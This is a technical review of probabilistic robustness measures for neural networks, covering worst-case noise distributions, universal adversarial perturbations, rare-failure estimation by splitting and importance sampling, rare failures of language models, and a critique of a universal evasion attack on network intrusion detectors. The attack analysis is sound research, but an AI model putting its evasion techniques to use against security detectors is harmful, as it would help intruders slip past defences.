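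Apart from sampling error, this procedure can only overstate the true minimum, because it searches only Gaussian mixtures and the lowest value over a subset of distributions can't be below the lowest value over all of them. Wang and colleagues bound the overstatement by how closely a mixture can approximate the worst distribution, but they don't calculate the bound for a real network. Their convergence theorem shows that the gradient of the training loss becomes small on average, which can happen far from the best solution. The estimate is therefore more conservative than one that assumes uniform noise, but it isn't a guaranteed lower limit.

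### The results and what they reveal about the search

The main experiments use a budget of 16/255, twice the usual one, and exclude images that the network misclassifies without noise. The mixtures have seven components and depend on both the image and its label.

| Measure | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Non-parametric PR, estimated | 76.29% | 86.84% |
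| PR, Laplace noise | 95.13% | 92.23% |
| PR, Gaussian noise | 95.28% | 92.42% |
| PR, uniform noise | 97.21% | 94.94% |

For ResNet-18, the learned noise causes errors on 23.7% of draws and uniform noise on 2.8%. Assuming uniform noise could therefore underestimate the failure rate by a factor of more than eight within the same perturbation budget. After PGD training, ResNet-18 scores 99.84% under uniform noise and 95.59% on the new measure. Wang and colleagues argue in their conference slides that PR under a fixed distribution becomes uninformative for such networks because it is always near 100%.

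The ranking of the two networks is less certain. ResNet-50 appears more than ten points more robust than ResNet-18, but each estimate used image features from the network under test. When Wang and colleagues used ResNet-18's features for both, the estimates were 76.27% for ResNet-18 and 80.12% for ResNet-50. With ResNet-50's features, they were 86.41% and 86.81%. Since the estimates err upwards, the lower ones are closer to the truth, and ResNet-50's published 86.84% is at least six points too high. Most of its lead came from the less effective search that used its own features.

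The clearest sign of an incomplete search comes from varying what the noise may depend on. These are the estimates for ResNet-18 with seven components:

| What the distribution may depend on | With up-sampler | Without up-sampler |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73.25% | 52.73% |
| Input | 84.17% | 69.00% |
| Label | 64.88% | 36.92% |
| Input and label | 76.27% | 51.76% |

A distribution that is allowed to depend on the input doesn't have to, so the true minimum in the second row can't be higher than in the first, yet the estimate is 11 points higher. The last row should likewise be no higher than the third, but it is higher by a similar amount. The optimiser therefore didn't reach the minimum in either case. Wang and colleagues conclude that stronger dependence consistently gives lower values, which the second row contradicts.

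Removing the up-sampler allows rougher patterns and lowers every estimate. Wang and colleagues left this version out of their main experiments because it required a lot of computation, was unstable and was hard to extend to larger images. Those are good reasons not to use it routinely, but its results show that noise within 16/255 can lower the estimate far below 76.29%.

### When the worst distribution is a single point

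Now let $\mathcal{P}$ contain every distribution that doesn't depend on the input, including single points. As the first section showed, mean PR under any of these is the average of $A(\delta)$ and can't be below universal accuracy. A distribution that always returns the most damaging perturbation reaches that limit exactly. Hence

$$\inf_{\omega}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[A(\delta)\big]=\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}A(\delta)=\text{universal accuracy}.$$

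If the noise must be the same for every input, the worst noise is therefore a universal attack. Wang and colleagues prove this equality in an appendix, where they treat the universal attack as the input-independent form of adversarial robustness.

*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020) described the same collapse for a single input. The worst distribution around an image shrinks to one point unless the objective also rewards entropy, which measures how spread out the distribution is.

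Excluding single-point distributions doesn't prevent the collapse to universal accuracy. A network's scores change continuously with its input, so an image that one perturbation pushes clearly into error stays wrong under perturbations very close to it. On a finite test set, noise spread over a tiny region around the worst universal perturbation can therefore cause the same errors. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reaches a related result for worst-case training, where a search that excludes single-point distributions can still recover the worst case. To get a measure that differs from universal accuracy, the assessor has to limit how concentrated the distribution can be, with a cap, an entropy term or a fixed tilt such as Rossolini's $\kappa$.

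The equality also lets us check the estimates against ordinary universal attacks. In *Universal Adversarial Training with Class-Wise Perturbations* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a single perturbation at 8/255 reduced a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.9% to 20.9%. Wang and colleagues' input-independent noise left their ResNet-18 at 91.10% at 8/255 and 73.25% at 16/255. The two networks were trained differently, but a gap this large suggests that the mixture search missed most of the possible reduction in accuracy. Benz and colleagues also computed a separate perturbation for each class, the single-point counterpart of label-dependent noise, and accuracy fell to about 10% or less in every class. With the label-dependent mixtures, accuracy was still 86.51% at 8/255.

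Wang and colleagues state that their measure is "not intended to design new attacks". It is meant for an assessor who wants to know a model's minimum robustness when the noise distribution is unknown. But the mathematical link to universal attacks holds regardless of that purpose, and it can help the assessor too. Searching for a universal attack is simpler than fitting a mixture, and the result is a valid upper bound on the input-independent minimum.

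The gap between clean and universal accuracy indicates how much the choice of ω matters. Mean PR equals clean accuracy when the noise is always zero, and falls to universal accuracy when every image gets the worst shared perturbation. For the ordinary network that Benz and colleagues tested, mean PR could be anywhere from 94.9% down to 20.9% or lower, depending on the noise. For their PGD-trained ResNet-18, the corresponding figures were 83.8% and 82.6%. Unless a stronger universal attack exists, the choice between uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise matters little for that network, as long as the noise stays within 8/255 and doesn't depend on the input.

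## Can sampling detect rare failures?

A simple way to estimate $PR(x)$ for a chosen perturbation distribution ω is to draw perturbations from ω, run the network on each one and count the errors. This requires no access to the network's weights and no assumptions about its structure. It works well when errors are fairly common, but measuring a failure rate of one in 100 million takes either an enormous number of draws or a more efficient method.

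### Counting errors

Let $p = 1 - PR(x)$ be the true failure probability and $\hat p$ the share of errors in $n$ independent draws. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that they differ by $t$ or more:

$$\mathbb{P}\big[|\hat p-p|\ge t\big]\le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

For an estimate within 0.01 of the truth at 95% confidence, set $t = 0.01$, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $n$:

$$n=\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times0.01^2}\approx 18{,}400.$$

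Xu and Singh get their 738 transformations from the same formula with $t = 0.05$. Making $t$ ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many samples.

The bound is sharper if all $n$ draws are correct. A network that fails with probability $p$ makes no errors in $n$ draws with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives $p \approx 3/n$, because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3. So 18,400 draws without an error show, at 95% confidence, only that the network fails on fewer than about one perturbation in 6,000.

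The linear cat classifier's failure probability was about $10^{-8}$. Confirming that a probability is no higher than that takes 300 million draws without an error. Estimating it with a standard error of 10% requires about 100 errors, which would take about ten billion draws. Webb and colleagues needed about an hour for five million draws on an image network with two million parameters. At that speed, the confirmation would take about 60 hours for a single image, and the estimate about 83 days.

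Testing too few random perturbations can give misleading results even at ordinary tolerances. Robey and colleagues used 100 per image, which Mu and Lim (2025), in *Get Global Guarantees*, criticise as unreliable when the failure rate is close to the tolerance. At $\rho = 0.01$, an image for which 2% of perturbations cause errors would still have a 40% chance of passing, since it passes whenever the 100 draws contain at most one error.

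### Splitting a rare event into common ones

Webb and colleagues avoid the need for billions of draws by using information that plain counting throws away, namely how close each correct answer came to being wrong. They use the score $s$ from their definition of failure, the highest wrong logit minus the true label's, which rises to zero as the network approaches an error. Their method, adaptive multi-level splitting, places thresholds $L_1 < L_2 < \dots < L_K = 0$ on the way to failure and uses the identity

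$$\mathbb{P}[s\ge0]=\mathbb{P}[s\ge L_1]\times\mathbb{P}[s\ge L_2\mid s\ge L_1]\times\cdots\times\mathbb{P}[s\ge 0\mid s\ge L_{K-1}].$$

Each factor can be large enough to estimate by counting, even if their product is tiny. In their main experiments the procedure was as follows:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbations from ω and compute their scores.
2. Set the threshold at the score that the top tenth reach, or at zero if that score is positive. Record the share of points at or above it.
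3. Discard the points below the threshold, and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 points again.
4. Move each copy by up to 1,000 small random steps, so that the copies spread out over the region above the threshold.
5. Return to step 2 with the new scores. Once the threshold is zero, multiply the recorded shares.

The moves in step 4 follow the Metropolis-Hastings rule. For uniform noise, the rule accepts a proposed step if the new point is inside the budget and above the threshold, and otherwise leaves the point where it was. If ω is not uniform, the rule also rejects some steps towards less likely points, at the rate that preserves ω's relative probabilities. Webb and colleagues adjust the step length so that the rule accepts roughly 23% of proposed steps.

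If eight successive shares are each one tenth, the estimate is $0.1^8 = 10^{-8}$. Computing it takes about 80 million network evaluations, and the same number of plain draws would produce 0.8 errors on average. If the moves gave independent points, each factor would have a relative variance of $0.9/(0.1\times10{,}000)$, and the standard error of the product would be about 8.5% of the estimate.

The network might also have no failures, in which case the thresholds would keep rising indefinitely. Webb and colleagues therefore stop when the running product falls below a chosen minimum, and report zero. This minimum can be very small ($e^{-250}$, or about $10^{-109}$, in one experiment), but a reported zero is still a statistical conclusion and not a proof.

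### How well the estimates match known values

Webb and colleagues could reliably check splitting on the small collision-prediction network because formal verification had already shown which properties the network could violate. Splitting found a violation for all 172 of these, including the eight that plain sampling had missed, and returned zero for the 328 that the network couldn't violate. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, while the ten billion draws used for plain sampling took about three minutes.

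The estimates from splitting and plain sampling agreed closely where plain sampling could measure the probability accurately. They also agreed on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images, where plain sampling used five billion draws, and on the two-million-parameter network, where splitting took five to fifteen minutes per estimate. CIFAR-10 needed more moves per copy than MNIST, whose images have about a quarter as many pixel values.

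These checks cover only the probabilities that plain sampling can reach, so they don't test the estimates for the rarest violations. In theory, the estimate is unbiased if the moves sample each region perfectly and the score varies continuously. In practice, the moves leave the copies partly correlated. Webb and colleagues found that keeping the top quarter or half of the samples, instead of the top tenth, biased the estimates for rarer events, especially with few moves.

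Tit and colleagues later changed both the thresholds and the moves. Their 2021 estimator, according to Zhao, uses a "last particle" method, which in its standard form removes only the lowest-scoring point at each step. With $N$ points, each step multiplies the estimate by $1-1/N$, so reaching $10^{-8}$ takes about $18.4N$ steps. In the ideal case with 10,000 points, the standard error falls from 8.5% to 4.3%. Their 2023 estimator uses Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which explores faster by using the network's gradients to guide longer moves. It needs access to those gradients, whereas the earlier methods need only the network's outputs. Both estimators still depend on how well the moves explore.

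### Failures with no path leading to them

Splitting finds rare failures by following rising scores, so it can miss a failure region if the inputs around it have low scores. For the same image, it could find a region with a probability of $10^{-9}$ because scores rise gradually towards it, but miss one with a probability of $10^{-6}$ because the scores just outside it are below the first threshold.

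The first 10,000 draws have only a 1% chance of including a point in B. If they don't, the points climb towards A and can't reach B in small steps, because the rule rejects every step into the low-scoring area around B. About 99 runs in 100 therefore give an estimate near $10^{-9}$, a thousand times too low. In the remaining run, one of the first 10,000 points is a failure, so the estimate is around $10^{-4}$.

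The average over a huge number of runs would be about right, but few assessors would do enough runs to see it. Webb and colleagues repeated their estimates 30 times and found very little variation. In this example, there is a 74% chance that all 30 runs would miss B, and their estimates would then vary just as little.

Three million plain draws would have a 95% chance of hitting B and would take far less computation than a nine-level splitting run, so it makes sense to run both. An attack such as PGD could also find an isolated region, but it wouldn't measure the region's probability.

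### Testing against a threshold

Often the assessor only needs to know whether the failure probability is below some limit, which can take few draws if the true value is far below it. By a standard formula that Mu and Lim use, showing that a failure probability is below 1% takes about 570 draws if the true value is 0.1%, but about 100,000 if it is 0.9%, allowing a 5% risk of error in each direction. The true value isn't known in advance, so it makes sense to check the evidence as it accumulates and stop once it is strong enough.

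If the assessor checks an ordinary 95% interval after every draw and stops at the first favourable result, the risk of a wrong verdict is well above 5%. An adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality uses wider limits that hold at every stopping point simultaneously. Zhao lists two methods that rely on it, PRoA and ProTIP. PRoA covers changes such as rotation. ProTIP tests image generators by comparing the pictures they produce from an original prompt with those they produce from a prompt with altered characters. A method by Baluta and colleagues uses Chernoff bounds, which are closely related to Hoeffding's inequality.

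All three methods need independent draws from ω but no knowledge of the network's internals. They guarantee a correct verdict with a chosen confidence, and isolated regions can't invalidate this guarantee because every perturbation is drawn afresh. But like plain sampling, they need too many samples to be practical for large networks when the limit is $10^{-8}$.

Mu and Lim argue that PRoA's confidence interval, the Agresti-Coull approximation, can be wrong for small samples, and recommend an exact binomial test. The concern is reasonable, but their example doesn't support it. With two errors in 30 draws and a limit of 1%, the approximation gives a lower bound of 1.53% on the failure rate. This is compatible with their exact test, which gives no evidence that the rate is below 1%. An exact test for a rate *above* 1% gives a p-value of 3.6%, which agrees with the approximation.

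PROVEN needs no draws at all. As Zhao explains, it encloses the network's output between two linear functions of the input and then applies Hoeffding's inequality. Suppose that for every perturbation in the budget, the score is at most $a\cdot\delta-b$, with $b>0$. If the entries of $\delta$ are independent, average zero and lie between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$, then

$$\mathbb{P}[s\ge0]\ \le\ \exp\!\left(-\frac{b^2}{2\varepsilon^2\|a\|_2^2}\right).$$

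The ratio $b/\|a\|_2$ is the distance from the input to the boundary of this linear function. At a distance of $6.1\varepsilon$, the formula guarantees a failure probability below $10^{-8}$. An attacker who changes all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image by the full $\varepsilon$ can move the input as far as $55\varepsilon$, so a probabilistic guarantee is possible where a worst-case one may not be. The method requires the network's weights and assumes that the noise is independent across pixels. The linear bounds also become looser as errors accumulate through the layers, so the method may fail to certify a safe network.

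### Dividing a budget between inputs and perturbations

For mean $PR$, the assessor has to decide how many inputs to test and how many perturbations to draw around each. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of $PR(x)$ between inputs, and $\sigma_w^2$ the average of $PR(x)(1-PR(x))$, which measures the randomness around a single input. With $m$ inputs and $r$ perturbations for each, the variance of the estimate is

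$$\frac{1}{m}\Big(\sigma_b^2+\frac{\sigma_w^2}{r}\Big).$$

If the total number of network runs, $mr$, is fixed, this is smallest at $r=1$, so it is best to use one perturbation for each new input. The 18,400 draws given by Hoeffding's inequality then estimate mean $PR$ over the whole population to within 0.01.

Suppose 90% of images never fail and the other 10% fail under half of their perturbations. With 10,000 test images and one perturbation each, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.22 percentage points. With 100 perturbations each it is 0.15 points, and further perturbations hardly help, because the remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of images. More perturbations are worthwhile when new images are expensive. If labelling a new image costs as much as 1,000 network runs, the best number of perturbations in this example is about 33 per image.

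Tolerance accuracy requires a decision on every input, so sampling one perturbation per input isn't enough. At $\rho=0.01$, the assessor needs 299 sampled perturbations to pass an input with 95% confidence, even if none of them causes an error.

A mean failure probability of $10^{-8}$ might mean that every input fails once in 100 million draws, or that one input in 100 million always fails. Splitting around each of 10,000 test images could detect the first kind of failure but would almost certainly miss the second.

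### What a sample can guarantee about a whole population

Mu and Lim give mean $PR$ another name, tower robustness, after the tower law for averaging averages. They derive limits on it from separate tests of each input. Each test asks whether the input's failure probability is at most $\kappa$, and gives a wrong answer with probability below $\alpha$. If a share $q$ of inputs pass, then

$$(1-\kappa)\,\frac{q-\alpha}{1+\alpha}\ <\ \text{mean }PR\ <\ 1-\kappa+\frac{\kappa q}{1-\alpha}.$$

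The lower limit uses a $PR$ of $1-\kappa$ for each input that truly meets the tolerance and zero for every other input. The upper limit uses 1 for each input that truly meets it and $1-\kappa$ for every other input. The terms in $\alpha$ allow for wrong verdicts. If 95% of inputs pass with $\kappa=\alpha=0.01$, mean $PR$ is between 92.1% and 99.96%.

Mu and Lim's published lower limits are valid but pessimistic, because their derivation has a sign error. Correcting it changes the denominator from $1+\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$, which raises a limit of 92.1% to 94.0%. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best published limit was just over 90.6%, for a network trained with Robey and colleagues' CVaR method, while PGD training gave slightly more than 80%. Those figures must come from strict settings, because with Mu and Lim's default of 0.1 for both $\kappa$ and $\alpha$, the published formula can't exceed 73.6%.

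The formula also treats $q$ as known, but 10,000 test images determine it only to within about 1.4 percentage points at 95% confidence. Averaging the results of one random perturbation per image estimates mean $PR$ directly, with the same precision and without $\kappa$ or $\alpha$. The tests are more useful for combining sampling with formal verification, because an input that a verifier has proved safe counts as a pass without any sampling.

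Blohm, Indri and colleagues (2025) make a different kind of global statement in *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification*. They sample inputs and check each one with a local robustness oracle, which is any procedure that decides whether an input has an adversarial example nearby. In the simplest case, the $3/n$ rule applies to inputs instead of perturbations. If 3,000 randomly chosen inputs all pass, then at 95% confidence at most 0.1% of the population would fail.

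That rule covers only one question, which must be fixed in advance. Blohm and colleagues draw a sample that forms an ε-net, which contains at least one point from every region in a given family whose probability is at least ε. Here ε is a probability, not the perturbation budget. A single sample can therefore support conclusions about many possible regions of fragile inputs. The required sample size does not depend on the number of input dimensions, the number of classes or the learning algorithm, so the method can be applied to networks too large to verify formally as a whole.

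The result allows a small share of inputs to be fragile, and it is only as reliable as the oracle that checks each input. An attack used as the oracle can miss failures, which makes the network look safer than it is, but a complete verifier may be too slow.

### Rare failures of language models

A chatbot that answers a billion requests a day will show a one-in-a-million fault about a thousand times daily, so developers also need to measure rare events. The randomness can come from the prompt or from the sampling of the model's output. Text lacks the small, continuous changes that splitting relies on, and researchers in 2026 dealt with this in several ways.

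Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often a random prompt makes a particular token (a word or word fragment) the model's top prediction. Their splitting method searches over the values in the model's final layer, which do vary continuously, and its score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit. They tested it on transformers with one, two and four layers, for probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$. The reference values came from 4.3 billion random prompts for each prompt distribution.

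Methods that searched directly among prompts often found no failure and estimated its probability as zero. A faster method, which treats parts of the internal activations as independent, tended to overestimate the probabilities of the rarest events. Splitting was closer to the truth on average, but its errors varied more from token to token. It also depends on a fitted distribution of activations, and some of the activations it samples may not correspond to any real text. The reference values are also uncertain for the rarest events, because an event with probability $10^{-9}$ occurs only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

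*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) applies splitting to commercial models through their public interfaces. A list of 200 random numbers determines each 40-token prompt, so a small change to the numbers gives a related prompt. The score is the length of the response, and a response of at least 20,000 tokens counts as a failure because it wastes computing resources.

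| Model and reasoning setting | Estimated failure probability | Prompts used |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 1.3 in 100 | 1,900 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 3.4 in 10,000 | 3,700 |

With 3,700 plain draws, an assessor would expect only about one failure from Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues also ran plain sampling on open models in four settings, and in each the average splitting estimate fell within plain sampling's 95% interval. They do not claim that splitting is accurate for much rarer events.

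Users would not see these rates, because the prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a geometric rule. Replacing the small model that supplies the tokens changed some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. For one model, the failure probability was 54.5% with its own tokens and 0.93% with another model's. The choice of ω matters at least as much here as it does for images.

### When the model's own word choices are random

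A language model can fail on only some attempts at the same prompt because it draws each token at random. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply splitting while the model generates its response. They keep a set of weighted partial responses and, at regular intervals, group them by signs of how each response is likely to turn out. Groups that seem more likely to lead to failures get more copies, and common groups get fewer. If a group with a total weight of 0.001 receives 100 copies, each copy gets a weight of 0.00001. The total weight of the responses that fail is the estimated probability of failure, and Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however they form the groups.

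On a small story-writing model, Liu and colleagues estimated the probability of a toxic story at $1.29\times10^{-5}$, compared with $1.24\times10^{-5}$ from about a million plain draws. Their estimate is the average of 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, and the standard deviation across runs was $2.0\times10^{-5}$, larger than the probability itself. Plain sampling with runs of the same size would have a standard deviation of about $2.9\times10^{-5}$. The method therefore halves the number of samples needed, a useful reduction but far smaller than splitting achieved on image networks. When they grouped the partial responses by toxicity score alone, the method did worse than plain sampling, probably because it is hard to predict how a story will end from its first few words.

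Importance sampling is the main alternative to splitting. It draws responses from an altered distribution $p^*$ that fails more often, then corrects for the alteration:

$$\mathbb{P}[\text{failure}]=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p^*}\!\left[\frac{p(y)}{p^*(y)}\,\mathbf 1[y\text{ fails}]\right].$$

If the altered model produces a certain bad response 1,000 times as often as the original, each occurrence counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) obtain such responses with Metropolis-Hastings moves suited to text. They cut a response at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new response according to how strongly it shows the rare property. They combine samples from models altered to different degrees to cover responses from typical to extreme.

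The correction works only if the altered model produces every important kind of failure. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) show what happens when it misses some. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write more secure code, which made some security errors too rare to appear in 2,000 attempts. To make the errors common again, they reversed training's change to the token probabilities and exaggerated the reversal. In their main example, 124 of 1,024 responses then failed.

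From that single batch, the method measures the failure rate and how fast its logarithm changes with the strength of the reversal. It then extrapolates linearly to estimate the trained model's failure rate. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting, at probabilities as low as a few in 100,000. Each estimate needed about 1,000 labelled responses and a few thousand unlabelled ones, whereas direct counting can require hundreds of thousands.

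Importance sampling on the same batches was about as accurate as extending the line for short expressions, where an error takes only one form. For longer functions, it was sometimes far off. In one task, none of the failing programs found by direct counting appeared in the amplified batch, and importance sampling estimated the failure rate at 1.3% of its measured value, compared with 131% from extending the line. Extending the line can also be inaccurate, because the logarithm of the rate may not change steadily all the way back. Its estimates were eight times too low for one target and five times too high for another.

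## Does the probabilistic objective explain the stronger attack?

Zhang and colleagues describe their attack on intrusion detectors as driven by probabilistic robustness, but they compute a radius rather than using any of these sampling methods. They argue that a low $PR(x)$ leads to a large all-adversarial radius $k$, which leads to a wide region of inputs on which one perturbation fools the detector, and so to a high error rate over all malicious traffic. The attack beat its rivals in most of their tests, but it may have won for other reasons.

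### From a probability to a radius

$PR(x)$ is an average over perturbations of a single input, whereas a universal attack uses one perturbation and averages its effect over many inputs. Zhao, who proposed $k$, calls $PR(x)$ a local measure and contrasts it with robustness over the whole input space. Zhang and colleagues obscure this difference when they write that PR can capture an attack's effect "as a probability over the data distribution", because that phrase describes mean PR, which the attack never computes.

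The radius $k$ isn't a local probability either. One correctly classified point near $x+\delta$ is enough to make $k$ small, just as one adversarial example is enough to make an input fail under robust accuracy. If the boundary is flat and at distance $b$ from the input, the largest possible $k$ is $\varepsilon-b$, so ranking inputs by $k$ is the same as ranking them by their distance to the nearest error, which is a worst-case measure.

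Even a very large $k$ guarantees little about $PR(x)$. The detector labels $x$ correctly, so the ball of failures can't reach $x$, and $k$ is at most $\|\delta\|_2$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. In the extreme case, a ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a point on the edge of the budget overlaps the budget in a lens that fits inside a ball of radius $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\varepsilon$. With 76 features, the lens therefore fills at most

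$$\left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)^{76}\approx 1.8\times10^{-5}$$

of the budget's volume. Uniform noise might cause errors far more often than that, but $k$ can't show it.

The attack also only estimates $k$, by walking from the adversarial example down the loss gradient to a correctly labelled point. A completed walk can overstate the true radius but not understate it. Uniform random draws inside the supposed ball would expose a gross overestimate. If 299 draws all gave errors, at most 1% of the ball would be correctly labelled, at 95% confidence. Zhang and colleagues report no such check. By contrast, in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* they proved that their substitute objective for PR is a lower bound on PR.

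### Are other real inputs inside the ball?

The geometric argument guarantees errors only for inputs within $k$ of a training input of the same class. Since $k$ can't exceed the budget, those inputs have to be very close to the training input.

Most photographs are further apart than common attack budgets. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) established that this is usually true of images from different classes, by a wide margin. Distances reported in *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) show that it also holds for most images of the same class. On CIFAR-10, the closest training and test images from different classes are 0.220 apart in the $L_\infty$ norm, about seven times the usual budget of 8/255. The nearest training image has the right class for only 18.23% of test images. (The paper's main table lists 81.77% as "accuracy", but that is the error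 rate.) For the other 82%, the nearest training image belongs to another class and is at least 0.220 away, so every training image of the right class is at least that far away too.

Yet universal attacks work on these images. Shafahi and colleagues reduced a network's accuracy from 95.2% to 13.9% at 8/255. Even if the attack succeeded on every test image that has a training image of the same class within 0.220, it must also have fooled the network on other images that make up at least 63% of the test set. No ball of guaranteed failures around a training image could have contained those other images, so the network must have had similar weaknesses around images that are far apart.

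Network flows may be different because many of them are nearly identical. Flood, Engelen and colleagues (2024), in *Bad Design Smells in Benchmark NIDS Datasets*, examined seven intrusion datasets, including CICIDS2018 and UNSW-NB15, and found millions of near-duplicate flows across them. In the 2017 predecessor of CICIDS2018, the denial-of-service attacks all target one default web page, and about 97% of the flows have a total backward packet size within 1% of 11,595 bytes. Yan, Lang and Li (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection*, trained a network on only 1% of another traffic dataset and still reached an F1 score of about 93%, which they attribute to high similarity between flows.

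So a small ball around one malicious flow could contain thousands of others. This is the best defence of the geometric argument, but near-duplicates would help the competing attacks too, since any perturbation that gets a flow misclassified by a small margin also works on its near-duplicates. A larger $k$ helps only if many malicious flows lie in the extra space. Zhang and colleagues publish no distances between flows. They could test the argument by counting how many of the misclassified test flows lie within the estimated radius of one of the 600 seed flows.

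The guarantee is weaker still because it applies only to the perturbation $\delta$ around which the attacker measured $k$. The attacker measures $k$ around adversarial examples made for single flows, never around $x+u$, where $u$ is the shared perturbation.

The guarantee also assumes that every flow moves by the same amount, but the attacker recalculates eight features separately for each flow. For example, adding ten forward packets raises the forward packet rate by 10 per second in a flow that lasts one second, and by 100 per second in a flow that lasts a tenth of a second.

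### What the gradient step does

In the ablation, choosing the largest $k$ from ten PGD runs added little, and most of the gain came from following the gradient of $k^*$. This is a problem for the explanation, because a wider failure region should help whether the attacker finds it by choosing among runs or by following a gradient. Zhang and colleagues might answer that the ten runs ended at nearly the same place, which left nothing to choose from. In that case, the difference between tall and wide peaks hardly matters for this detector.

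The formula for the estimate suggests another account. Each step of the walk has length $\varepsilon/50$ and goes against the direction $n_t$ in which the loss rises fastest. If the walk takes $T$ steps from $x^{\text{adv}}$ to $x'$, then

$$x^{\text{adv}}-x'=\frac{\varepsilon}{50}\sum_{t=1}^{T}n_t,\qquad \hat k=\frac{\varepsilon}{50}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T}n_t\Big\|_2 .$$

The detector is built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so its scores are linear within each of many small regions. With two labels and cross-entropy loss, $n_t$ is constant within each region. A tiny change to $x$ therefore usually changes neither the directions nor the number of steps, so the exact derivative of $\hat k$ is zero almost everywhere.

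The attack evidently gets a useful direction from somewhere. The pseudocode doesn't specify which quantities the software holds fixed when it differentiates. If it treats $x'$ and $\delta$ as constants, the gradient is

$$\frac{x^{\text{adv}}-x'}{\|x^{\text{adv}}-x'\|_2}=\frac{\sum_t n_t}{\big\|\sum_t n_t\big\|_2}.$$

This is the average direction of the loss gradient between the boundary and the adversarial example, so an attacker could take the same step without using PR. Even with the exact radius, the gradient of $k$ points the same way as the gradient of an ordinary loss when the boundary is flat.

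This account would fit the finding that the full attack and its four reduced versions performed alike at budgets below 0.06. If the detector is nearly linear at that scale, all these directions are nearly the same. At larger budgets the boundary can curve more, and gradients taken beyond it may give better directions than the whole displacement from $x$ to $x^{\text{adv}}$, which the reduced versions use. A fifth version could test this by using the plain loss gradient at $x^{\text{adv}}$ as the correction. If it matched the full attack, the radius would not be needed to explain the full attack's advantage.

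### The comparison that is missing

All five competing attacks in the main comparison maximise some property of the network's internal activations, and none of their objectives includes the true label or the detector's decision. Other researchers designed the two activation attacks for attackers who have no training data, and Shafahi and colleagues describe data-independent attacks as slightly weaker than attacks that use data. Zhang and colleagues gave these attacks real flows, though, so a lack of data doesn't explain their weaker results here. The new attack uses the label throughout, in PGD and in the walk to the boundary, which may explain its advantage.

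The obvious control is an attack that optimises the error rate over inputs. Zhang and colleagues' formal objective does this without using PR or $k$. It measures the share of malicious flows that the detector labels benign after one shared, feasible perturbation. Shafahi and colleagues' capped average loss is a direct substitute for the error rate. With the same 5,000 training images and ten passes, their method beat the 2016 algorithm, which corrects one image at a time, on every network they compared.

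| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Under the 2016 attack | Under direct optimisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 99.3% | 24.87% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 95.2% | 20.0% | 13.9% |
| ImageNet, Inception-v1 | 69.7% | 40.7% | 19.8% |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 70.9% | 36.0% | 22.5% |

The new attack on intrusion detectors also corrects one flow at a time. With 600 flows, 20 passes and up to 1,000 gradients per correction, it can use 12 million gradients. The same computation would be enough for 20,000 steps of direct optimisation over the whole seed set.

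Some evidence suggests that direct optimisation would produce a weaker attack. In the 2025 paper, a universal attack with cross-entropy loss did much worse than the correlation attack, and in the 2026 step-size test the new attack beat a plain universal attack at its best setting. But the plain attack in the step-size test appears to use the same flow-by-flow loop, and the table above suggests that the loop itself can make an attack much weaker. The missing control would need little compute, since the experiments ran on a laptop.

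Zhang and colleagues report false negative rates, accuracy and F1 scores, but not the PR of any detector they attacked. A method for measuring it was available, since the *PRBench* team had measured PR on 229 networks. A useful experiment would compare the new attack with the correlation attack at a budget of 0.09, where both have a false negative rate of 72%. It would add random noise to the perturbed flows and count how often the detector recovers. If the new attack finds wider failure regions, its successes should survive more noise than the correlation attack's.

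### The proof for the feature weights

PX-UAP gives more of the budget to influential features. Its proof uses Integrated Gradients scores in place of each feature's actual contribution to the "benign" score, and the two can rank features differently.

Suppose they agree perfectly. The weights can still make the attack worse. Take two features with average slopes of 2 and 1 and a perturbation that already points in the direction $(2,1)$. If we treat the score as linear and set the budget to 1, this perturbation raises the benign score by $\sqrt5$, or 2.24. The features' contributions are in the ratio 4 to 1, so their scaled scores are 1 and 0.25 and their softmax weights are 0.68 and 0.32. After reweighting and rescaling to the budget, the perturbation raises the benign score by only 2.18. No reweighting could have helped, because the original direction was already the best. Zhang and colleagues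 call their result a "first-order improvement guarantee", but their proof leaves out the rescaling step that causes the loss.

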